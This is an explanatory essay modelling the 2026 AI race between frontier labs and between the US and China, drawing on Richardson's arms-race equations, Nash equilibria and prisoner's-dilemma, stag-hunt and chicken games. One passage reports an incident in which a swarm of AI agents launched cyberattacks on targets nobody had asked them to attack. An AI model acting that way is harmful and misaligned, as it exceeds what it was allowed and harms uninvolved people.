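# Modelling the AI race as an equilibrium: feedback between AI progress, rivalry and arms control

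## The two AI races and the tools used to model them

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence sooner than a rival. Two are under way. The first is among a few frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete for customers, staff and investment. The second is between the United States and China, which compete for economic and military advantage. Economists and political scientists study both races with small mathematical models in which each side's progress changes what the other side does. They want to know whether such a system settles into a steady state, keeps escalating, or can reach different outcomes depending on where it starts.

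The players in the two races make different choices. A lab chooses how fast to move, which includes how much computing power to buy, how soon to train the next model and when to release it. It also chooses how much staff and computing to spend on safety, and which public commitments to make. A government mostly acts indirectly. It can restrict its own labs by law and its rival's labs by controlling exports of advanced chips, and it can negotiate agreements with other states. The US and China differ in how far the government steers the speed of AI development. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) attributes American AI mainly to private investment and Chinese AI to state planning, and warns that the race framing obscures the two countries' different goals. A model that treats the US and China as identical players leaves out these differences.

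The races are linked. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts the argument of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that labs in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects pull ahead. With an eight-month lead, American labs can delay for a total of eight months for the sake of caution, unless something widens the lead again. This is why people who want the labs to slow down often want tighter chip controls too. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their task is largely to avoid squandering it.

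### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the labs believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to buy time. They added that each lab and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means holding capability back so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wanted the means to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

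Press counts of the signatories differ, mainly because people kept signing. The count on launch day was 1,134, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter's page soon showed 1,171, and by early August the software developer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

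John Schulman of the lab Thinking Machines said he signed the letter because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In game theory, common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A lab may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it gains little from that willingness while it cannot tell whether they share it.

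Amodei went further in September. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the case for slowing rests on two developments. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

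1. Each lab admits outside evaluators with employee-like access, who check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

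None of this amounts to a halt, and Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then a White House accord had endorsed similar evaluators, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. The November essay outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reported that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in training.

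Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September proposal, but President Trump did not. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and offered himself as a sufficient guardrail. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that he also said a slowdown would benefit China, while Chinese state media called the same proposal an American containment strategy. If one side's gain were always the other's loss, at most one of these claims could be right. European governments replied that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not suggested a halt. Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, saw little prospect of major safety legislation or global cooperation before a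 serious incident.

The rest of the dispute also involves commercial interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to list on the stock market. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is fair, because a leader that persuades everyone to slow down equally keeps its lead. But whether the followers would be better off racing depends on how large the danger is.

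Mowshowitz (2026) objected from the opposite direction in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence induces others to race.

Each lab may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Within weeks of the September essay, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally modelled the conditions under which labs that care only about profit would still slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

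### Two meanings of equilibrium

People who discuss the AI race often speak of its "equilibrium", and they use the word for two different things.

The first is a steady state, a level at which a changing system stops changing. Take the leader's lead over the follower, in months, with invented numbers. Suppose the leader gains 3 months a year by outspending the follower, while diffusion (the flow of know-how through publication, imitation, hiring or theft) erases a quarter of the lead each year. Next year's lead is then

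$$L_{\text{next}} = L + 3 - 0.25L.$$

The lead stops changing at 12 months, where the 3 months gained equal the quarter lost. A lead of 20 months shrinks to 18, then 16.5, then about 15.4. A lead of 4 months grows to 6, then 7.5, then about 8.6. Both move towards 12, so the steady state is stable, meaning the system returns to it after a small push. Nobody in this example makes any decisions, and the lead changes only through these fixed rules for gain and loss.

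A Nash equilibrium describes decisions in a game, where each player makes a choice and receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. The payoff can include whatever the player cares about. Fudenberg and Koh count only profit, so a disaster matters to their firms because it ends their profits. They note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other players' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing only its own.

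Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 16. Each picks a speed, takes a share of the market equal to its share of their combined speed, and pays 1 for every unit of speed:

$$\text{payoff}_1 = 16 \cdot \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2} - s_1.$$

If both labs go at speed 1, each gets half the market and pays 1, for a payoff of 7. But if one lab moved to speed 3, it would take three quarters of the market, worth 12, and pay 3, for a payoff of 9, while its rival's payoff would drop to 3. So going at speed 1 is not a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is for both labs to go at speed 4, with a payoff of 4 each. From there, a lab that slowed to 3 would get about 3.86, and one that sped up to 5 would get about 3.89. The equilibrium is worse for both labs than going at speed 1, but neither can reach that outcome by acting alone.

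This example shares its worst feature with the prisoner's dilemma, the game named in Axios's headline, but not every race has payoffs like these.

The two meanings coincide in one common case. Suppose the labs in the example take turns, each choosing its best response to the other's last speed. Starting from 1, the responses are 3, then about 3.93, then almost exactly 4, where they stay. The game's Nash equilibrium is then also the steady state of this process. People who speak loosely of "the equilibrium" of the AI race often assume that this always happens.

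A Nash equilibrium in an AI race need not be a steady state. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g$. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. If that firm moves at speed $a$, the distance changes at the rate $a - g$. If $g$ is 0.6, a number invented for illustration, two firms racing at speed 1 move 0.4 further above the threshold every period. This is a Nash equilibrium if neither firm gains by slowing down alone, but the hazard never reaches a steady state unless it levels off as the distance grows. If both firms instead reach the threshold and then move at 0.6, the distance stays at zero. Whether their choices are also a Nash equilibrium depends on the payoffs.

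A steady state can also exist without a Nash equilibrium. Enforcement of a treaty could keep the two labs in the market example at speed 1 for years, even though each lab would still gain by breaking the treaty.

### Feedback

Whether a steady state is stable depends on feedback, the way a change in a system acts back on itself. A balancing loop shrinks a change. Diffusion did this in the first example: the larger the lead, the more of it leaked away. A reinforcing loop enlarges a change. Suppose instead that the lead feeds itself, because better AI does better AI research and adds a quarter to the lead each year, while the follower claws back a fixed 3 months:

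$$L_{\text{next}} = L + 0.25L - 3.$$

The steady state is again 12 months, but it is now unstable, so two races with nearly the same lead today can have different winners. A lead of 13 months grows to 13.25 and then 13.56, and keeps growing at an increasing rate. If the lead is only 11 months, it shrinks to 10.75 and then 10.44, and the leader eventually falls behind.

Much of the 2026 argument is about which feedback loops exist and how strong they are. Recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first worry, is a reinforcing loop in capability. Mowshowitz's complaint describes another, in which one lab's speed makes the others speed up. Amodei claims that a third loop, the "race to the top", promotes safety. He says that when job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. The mechanism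 is plausible, though the evidence for its strength is Amodei's own account of recruiting. Bauschard raises a loop between states. An overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that its chance to act is running out, and China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work. If so, a wider lead would add less safety than the budget arithmetic implies.

The main balancing loop is fear of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard never falls and can rise as capability moves further above the safety threshold, which gives firms just above the threshold a reason to stop and let safety catch up. The loop stops working further above the threshold. In the pattern of play that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, two level firms pause while they are not too far above the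 threshold but race once they are beyond that range, because safety would then need a long time to catch up and each further step adds no more to the hazard than the one before.

### What a model can and cannot settle

A model can be used to work out which conditions lead to which behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. When it is high, the reverse holds. In between, both are equilibria, and which one the two firms end up in depends on what each expects of the other. They also find that faster safety progress and more patient firms favour restraint, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Whether "no lab will ever slow down alone" is true therefore depends on the size of the hazard and other conditions, not just on the fact of competition.

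The model cannot show which case the world is in. Someone would first have to measure the hazard at a given level of capability, the rate at which safety research advances, and how much a lab loses when a rival moves ahead. Fudenberg and Koh leave all of these as symbols. Amodei estimates that slowing might give an extra year or two and that a dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, but these estimates are one informed person's judgement.

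Even the lead is hard to define. Bauschard asks which capabilities it refers to, by how much and for how long, given that one country may have the better model while the other has AI running in more of its factories. The models reduce the lead to a single number, and their results can change a lot when the inputs change. In the first example above, if diffusion erases half of the lead each year instead of a quarter, the steady-state lead falls from 12 months to 6, and American labs have less time for caution without falling behind.

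## Arms races as action and reaction: Richardson's equations and their record

Most people think of an arms race as each side arming because the other does. A model in which a lead grows and shrinks by fixed rules leaves this out. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to put the idea into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war and that arms on one side mean arms on the other, and Richardson cited him. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) credits the equations with capturing a common view of how the war came about.

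### The equations and their steady state

Call the two countries' levels of armament $x$ and $y$. In Richardson's model they change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

The coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly cost and fatigue slow each country's buildup, an effect that grows with the arms it already has. The terms $g$ and $h$ represent standing grievances that do not depend on either country's arms, and they are negative when a country is content.

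In a steady state both rates are zero, so $ax = ky + g$ and $by = lx + h$. The second equation gives $y = (lx + h)/b$. Putting that into the first and multiplying by $b$ gives $abx = klx + kh + bg$, and therefore

$$x^* = \frac{kh + bg}{ab - kl}, \qquad y^* = \frac{lg + ah}{ab - kl}.$$

The steady state is stable if $ab > kl$. If country 1 adds one unit of arms, the level at which country 2 settles rises by $l/b$, which in turn raises the level at which country 1 settles by $kl/(ab)$. When this fraction is below one, each round of reaction is smaller than the last, and the total increase is finite. When it is above one, each round is larger than the last, and the increase grows without limit.

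If $a = b = 1$, $g = h = 10$ and both sides are equally reactive, the formula simplifies to $x^* = 10/(1-k)$.

| Reaction ($k = l$) | Level at which each side settles | Years to close half the gap to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 6.9 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 13.9 |
| 1.1 | never settles | – |

Armament is proportional to $1/(1-k)$, where $k$ is the strength of each side's reaction to the other. Economists call this factor the arms race multiplier, and *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) describes it in a survey of the field. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies armament by five, and raising it to 0.95 doubles armament again. Two rivals can therefore become far more heavily armed without entering a runaway race. Similarly, cutting $k$ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves what both sides hold.

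Early on, a stable race near the threshold looks much like an unstable one. If both sides start with nothing, each has 9.5 after a year when the reaction is 0.9, and 10.5 when it is 1.1. After five years the figures are 39 and 65. Only the first race levels off, but an observer with a few years of noisy data could easily mistake one for the other.

Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. With a reaction of 0.6, two countries in the example settle at 25 each. If a third joins, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds the drag of 1, so none of them settles. A race among several frontier labs could be unstable for the same reason, even if any two of them alone would settle.

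Stability also depends on what a country reacts to. Richardson tried a version in which each side responds to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, $K(y - x)$, instead of the rival's level. A country's own arms then slow its buildup in two ways, by adding to its costs and by narrowing the gap, and the system is always stable. With $K = 1.1$ and the other numbers unchanged, both sides settle at 10. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur. He did not doubt that rivalry of this kind had some effect.

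A stable solution does not guarantee peace. Richardson thought that runaway arming could end in war, but his equations do not model the decision to fight. Two countries whose arms levels have settled at 100 each might be in more danger than two whose levels are still climbing past 20.

### Richardson's own test

Richardson needed $x$ to take negative values before he could compare the equations with history, because countries can be on better than neutral terms. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) therefore redefined $x$ as threats minus co-operation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as co-operation. Richardson then used the defence budgets of two opposing alliances, in millions of pounds. The gap in the last row is the difference between the first two rows.

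| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Gap | 31.4 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 44.4 |

Richardson assumed that the alliances were alike ($k = l$ and $a = b$) and that co-operation stayed constant, then added the two equations together. The yearly increase in total spending, plotted against the total, should then lie on a straight line with slope $k - a$. The increases were £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million, which lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. A positive slope means that reaction outweighed drag, so the steady state was unstable. The line reaches zero at about £195 million, slightly below the £199 million the alliances spent in 1909. Richardson interpreted this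 zero point as the amount of defence spending that the good will between them would just have offset. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him as "incredulous about the marvelously good fit".

Four data points are a weak test of a line with two adjustable parameters, and any total that grows exponentially above some base would give a straight line here, whatever drove the growth. Smith calls this an identification problem. The same pattern could arise without either country reacting to the other, for example if arms industries lobbied at home or both countries were arming against a third.

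Richardson's equations can also be tested against the gap between the two alliances' budgets, which adding the budgets together hides. Under his assumptions, subtracting one equation from the other shows that this gap should approach a fixed level in ever smaller steps. Instead, it widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, before narrowing by 6.9 in 1913, when Germany's budget jumped from 68.2 to 95.4. A delayed German response to years of French and Russian growth would be consistent with Richardson's general idea, but not with the equations he fitted.

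Richardson acknowledged the limits of his equations. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951), he counted only three great arms races, too few for reliable statistics, and called treating nations as deterministic "a caricature".

### Later tests

Later researchers had longer records and better statistics, but they still had to decide whether to measure spending, its share of national income or the number of warheads, which exchange rate to use, and how many years a reaction takes. A failed test may mean that the model is wrong or only that one of these choices was. Smith also warns that a researcher can keep changing the specification until the results confirm what they already believed.

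In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) examined twelve pairs of spending records that scholars had commonly proposed as arms races. They used causality tests, which ask whether one country's past spending helps predict the other's spending beyond what the other's own past spending predicts. In most pairs it did not. Where they found interdependence, the data did not support the specific form of Richardson's equations.

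Even for the Cold War, Dunne and colleagues call the evidence on the United States and the Soviet Union ambiguous and very dependent on how the researcher sets up the equations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank arguing one side of an American policy dispute, concludes that the United States does not appear to have been the lead cause of an action-reaction race in any case. It cites American build-ups that the Soviets did not answer and American restraint that they met with new programmes. Such cases are evidence against the idea that states react automatically to each other's arms decisions, but they cannot show that the average reaction was zero, particularly when the people choosing them have a position to defend.

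The model has had its best results with India and Pakistan, but even these vary between studies. Hou (2009), in *Arms Race, Military Expenditure and Economic Growth in India*, reviews the attempts. Hollist fitted several variants to 1949–73 and mostly got reaction coefficients with the wrong sign. Deger and Sen, using 1960–85 and controlling for economic conditions, found that an extra dollar of Indian spending went with about 8 cents more Pakistani spending the next year, while Pakistan's spending had no detectable effect on India's. Their estimates also imply a drag of about 0.48 a year for India and 0.38 for Pakistan. With these figures, $ab$ is almost forty times $kl$, which is far from a runaway race under Richardson's condition.

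Oren added a measure of India's and Pakistan's hostile acts for 1947–90. Both countries armed in response to hostility, but each cut its spending when the other's rose. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith found the clearest support yet for Richardson's equations. In data for 1962–96, the two budgets kept to a long-run relationship, with India spending about twice as much as Pakistan. Each country's past spending also helped to predict the other's.

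Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, repeated the exercise with revised figures, which moved the ratio from 2.0 to 2.5. When they extended the data to 2003, the evidence for any long-run relationship weakened. They could recover one by allowing for a break in 1996, shortly before both countries tested nuclear weapons. Hou objects that this break was ad hoc, but her own tests on 1960–2007, which also allow for a break, support an enduring arms race. It seems fair to say that the two countries' budgets moved together for decades, but that nobody has shown how much of this was each country reacting to the other.

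Other researchers pool many countries instead of following one pair. Dunne and colleagues used data on 136 countries for 1988–2003, with income, population, war and democracy among the controls. Rivals' spending had a small effect on a country's own military spending, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when they left out most members of the Cold War alliances and added the combined spending of neighbours and regional powers, this wider measure had a strong positive effect. One explanation they offer is emulation, in which countries buy the equipment their neighbours buy whether or not they feel threatened. Pooling assumes that all countries react equally strongly, and it could hide a few real races among many pairs that ignore each other. But studies of a single pair do not always find a reaction either. *China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific* (2019) reports no econometric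 evidence that the two countries' military budgets interact.

Smith concludes that there is limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Anyone modelling the AI race therefore can't simply take a value of $k$ from past arms races. A model with a strong and constant reaction between the US and China, or between two labs, assumes a pattern that researchers have struggled to find even among countries that were openly arming against each other.

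### Reflexes and choices

The unstable coefficients point to the main objection to the model, which is that its countries react by reflex. They have no goals, no budget and no view of what the rival will do next. Richardson admitted this, saying in a remark that Smith quotes that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". If a treaty lets each side inspect the other, or a new government takes office, $k$ may change, and the equations cannot be used to predict by how much.

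One reply is that people who do stop to think may behave in the same way. Suppose country 1 chooses its arms to maximise

$$(ky + g)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}ax^2 - \text{harm from the rival's arms}.$$

In this model, a country values each unit of its own arms, $x$, more when its rival's arms, $y$, are greater. The cost of its arms rises with the square of their total, and it cannot change the harm done by the rival's arms. Its best response is $x = (ky + g)/a$. If it closes the gap to that level at rate $a$, its arms change at the rate $ky - ax + g$, which is Richardson's equation. When both countries behave this way, the steady state is also a Nash equilibrium. Whether both would be better off with fewer arms, as in a prisoner's dilemma, depends on how much harm each country's arms do to the other.

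In this derivation, $k$ is positive only if a rival's arms make one's own more valuable. A country so far behind that more weapons would not help might give up instead, and Richardson's 1951 equations included a term for this, called submissiveness. Hou also describes an earlier model by McGuire in which a government divides its resources between missiles and civilian goods. The government buys missiles until the cost of one more equals the combined benefit of better deterring the rival and weakening its ability to retaliate.

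Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito took the same idea further by asking what the missiles would do in a war. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Each missile fired in a first strike destroys half an enemy missile on average. Each missile that survives can kill 100,000 people in retaliation. Each country believes that the threat of 10 million deaths would deter its rival, so it wants 100 missiles to survive an attack:

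$$x = 0.5y + 100, \qquad y = 0.5x + 100.$$

These are the same as Richardson's steady-state lines, but the reaction coefficient is now a property of the weapons, and the "grievance" is the size of the force needed to deter. Both sides settle at 200.

Suppose also that an attacker would accept 1 million deaths from retaliation, which 10 surviving missiles would cause. If both countries have 15 missiles, whichever strikes first leaves the other with 7.5 and can expect 750,000 deaths, so either could attack and expect losses it would accept. At 100 missiles each, a first strike leaves 50, enough to kill 5 million people. That is more than the attacker would accept but fewer than either side thinks it needs for deterrence. At 200 or more each, both are deterred. Building up from 15 to 200 therefore makes war less likely, and disarming from 200 to 15 makes it more likely. Intriligator and Brito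 (1984) are best known for showing, in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, that both arms races and disarming races can lead to either peace or war.

They also showed that a race in weapon quality can make a crisis more dangerous. In the example, if better guidance raises the kill rate from 0.5 to 0.9 while both countries stay at 200 missiles, a first strike leaves 20 missiles instead of 100. Both countries lose their deterrent, and each would need 1,000 missiles to restore it.

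The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. Hou notes that it has no theoretical grounds for assuming that the attacker always aims at missiles and the victim always at cities. Most later variants were less reassuring about arms races, and in them mutual disarmament to moderate levels need not raise the risk of war. Still, the model improves on Richardson's in one respect, because analysts can use evidence to argue about a missile's accuracy, which is hard to do with a coefficient for fear.

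Political scientists arrived at the idea behind the reaction terms separately, through the security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in 1978. He argued that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so states with no wish to attack can still end up arming against each other. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when a state cannot tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

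Richardson's equations allow for this. If both countries in the runaway case, where the reaction is 1.1, are content, so that $g = h = -10$, there is an unstable steady state at 100. They disarm if both start at 90, but arm without limit if both start at 110, even though neither has any quarrel with the other. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions, $g$ and $h$, comes from defensiveness, $k$ and $l$. The distinction matters for policy because reassurance and inspection can reduce fear but do little about an ambition to dominate.

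Most of these replies keep the assumption that each extra unit of arms is worth no more than the one before. Smith reports a later argument by Brito and Intriligator that new military technologies with increasing returns would mean the end of Richardson's framework. With such returns, there could be several steady states, and arms control might move both sides from a costly one to a cheaper one. AI that speeds up its own development would be a strong case of increasing returns.

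### A cybersecurity descendant

A recent model of AI in cybersecurity keeps the idea of action and reaction but gives the two sides different jobs. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, a defender chooses an amount of AI, $D$, and an attacker chooses $A$. With some relabelling, the chance of a breach is

$$q = \frac{q_0\,P(A)}{q_0\,P(A) + (1 - q_0)\,(1 + E(A)\,D)}.$$

The starting chance, without AI on either side, is $q_0$. The attacker's AI makes attacks more potent, which raises $P$ from its starting value of 1. It also finds ways around existing defences, which lowers $E$, the protection from each unit of defensive AI.

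In an invented example, a starting chance of 20% and a defence with $E \times D = 3$ give a breach chance of about 6%. If the attacker's AI doubles the potency of attacks, the chance rises to 11%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the chance rises to 17%. This further increase depends on there being a defence to erode, so defensive spending can itself give the attacker a reason to invest. In Bono's simulations, the attacker's best response to a stronger defence is often to invest more at first, then less once breaches become too hard to achieve, a pattern that a constant $k$ cannot reproduce.

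Bono proves that the model has at most one steady state with investment on both sides if $\sqrt{P(A)/E(A)}$ is strictly concave, meaning that each further unit of attacking AI raises it by less than the last. This holds when attack potency has diminishing returns and defences erode no faster than $1/(1 + \beta A)$, where $\beta$ sets the speed of erosion. If defences erode exponentially, several steady states are possible. When the model has only one equilibrium and best responses are bounded, gradual adjustment leads to it from any starting point. A defender that starts late then suffers more breaches along the way but reaches the same equilibrium.

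If erosion is steep, both sides still spend heavily where the race settles, and the model implies only that their spending stops rising. Bono does not estimate $\beta$ from data, so it is not known whether real defences meet the condition.

The defender can improve its position without outspending the attacker by using alerts from one system to protect others. Suppose an organisation has ten systems to protect and a fixed capacity to process security alerts. If alerts on one system reveal nothing about the others, the first unit of attacking AI is ten times as effective, relative to the first unit of defensive AI, as it would be against a single system. This factor falls to about 1.8 if each alert is half as useful for the other systems as for its own, and to 1 if it is equally useful for all ten.

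## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: what the payoffs decide

In Richardson's model, countries arm automatically, without weighing their options. In the simplest models where they do weigh them, each of two players chooses either restraint or racing, and the prediction depends on how the players rank the four possible outcomes. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* applied this idea to AI early on and argued that anything that changes the payoffs from cooperating or defecting can also change which game the players are in. Most of the later debate is about what those payoffs are.

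The table gives one player's own payoffs, with the letters that game theorists usually use.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | $R$, the reward for mutual restraint | $S$, the "sucker's payoff" |
| Player races | $T$, the temptation to race alone | $P$, the punishment for mutual racing |

Three orderings matter most for the AI race.

| Game | Ordering | Prediction |
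|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $T > R > P > S$ | Both race |
| Stag hunt | $R > T > P > S$ | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | $T > R > S > P$ | One races and the other yields |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both players would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

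As an example with invented numbers, suppose that, leaving danger aside, mutual restraint is worth 6 points to each player and mutual racing is worth 4. A player that races alone gets 10 and leaves its rival with 0. So racing gains a player 4 points whatever the rival does. The next step is to subtract the expected harm from a catastrophe, which falls equally on both players no matter who causes it.

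| Cost to each if one races | Cost to each if both race | $R$ | $T$ | $P$ | $S$ | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | −2 | −1 | Chicken |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | −6 | −5 | Harmony: both hold back |

Which game applies depends on how much danger each racer adds. If one racer alone adds more than 4, nobody wants to race against a restrained rival, so a stag hunt fits a danger that one reckless developer can cause alone, such as losing control of a powerful AI. If a second racer adds more than 4, nobody wants to join a race that has already begun, so chicken fits a danger that requires two racers, such as a crisis between closely matched rivals that ends in war.

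Players in a stag hunt need to trust each other. In the example, a player that holds back gains 1 if its rival does the same and loses 4 if the rival races, so it should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident in the rival's restraint. If the harm from anyone racing rises from 5 to 8, the threshold falls to 50%. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint under a safety pact is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

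In chicken, by contrast, a player does best by visibly committing to race before its rival does. If neither can commit, the example also has an equilibrium in which each races with a probability of 75%. There is then a 56% chance that both race, which is the outcome they both like least.

Watching the race does not reveal which game it is. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries are not ready to slow down. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would two players in a stag hunt who distrust each other.

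### RAND's model of the race to AGI

The fullest case for treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma comes from the American research organisation RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline speed or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first country to build AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ when AGI arrives.

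The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3, the gain is $0.2 \times 80 = 16$. If $c$ is 10, accelerating alone is worth 66 and mutual restraint 60, so both countries accelerate. If $c$ is 20, accelerating alone is worth 56 and the game becomes a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. So despite the report's title, its model gives a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small compared with the advantage of being first.

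Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large $c$ becomes. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur $c$ whether or not it accelerates too, so holding back would lower its payoff by 16 without making it safer.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic because, in their model, it would require the slower strategy to be more likely to win. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which they say future work could change. With $c$ at 10, an extra loss of more than 16 when both accelerate would turn the example into chicken.

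In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, $C$ is the return per round from mutual restraint, and $F$ is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With $c$ at 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, $C$ must exceed $F$ by 6, but if the chance is 10%, a difference of 0.67 is enough.

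A distant AGI therefore makes restraint easier, but only if caution is beneficial in the meantime. If the faster country earns more before AGI arrives, as seems likely when customers want the newest model, a long wait makes restraint harder. If accelerating is worth 1 more per round and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, $c$ would have to exceed 25 instead of 16.

The assumed gap between $A$ and $B$ most needs evidence. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, but this global figure is little help in working out how much more the first country would get than the second. They acknowledge that a follower might benefit from the leader's work, and that China may care more about using AI widely than about building the best model. Either would shrink the gap. The gap would widen if economic feedback turned a temporary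 lead into a lasting constraint on the rival, and RAND has modelled when this happens.

### Why caring about relative power produces racing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the prisoner's dilemma by another route. They measure a country's security as

$$U_i = m_i - \psi\, m_j,$$

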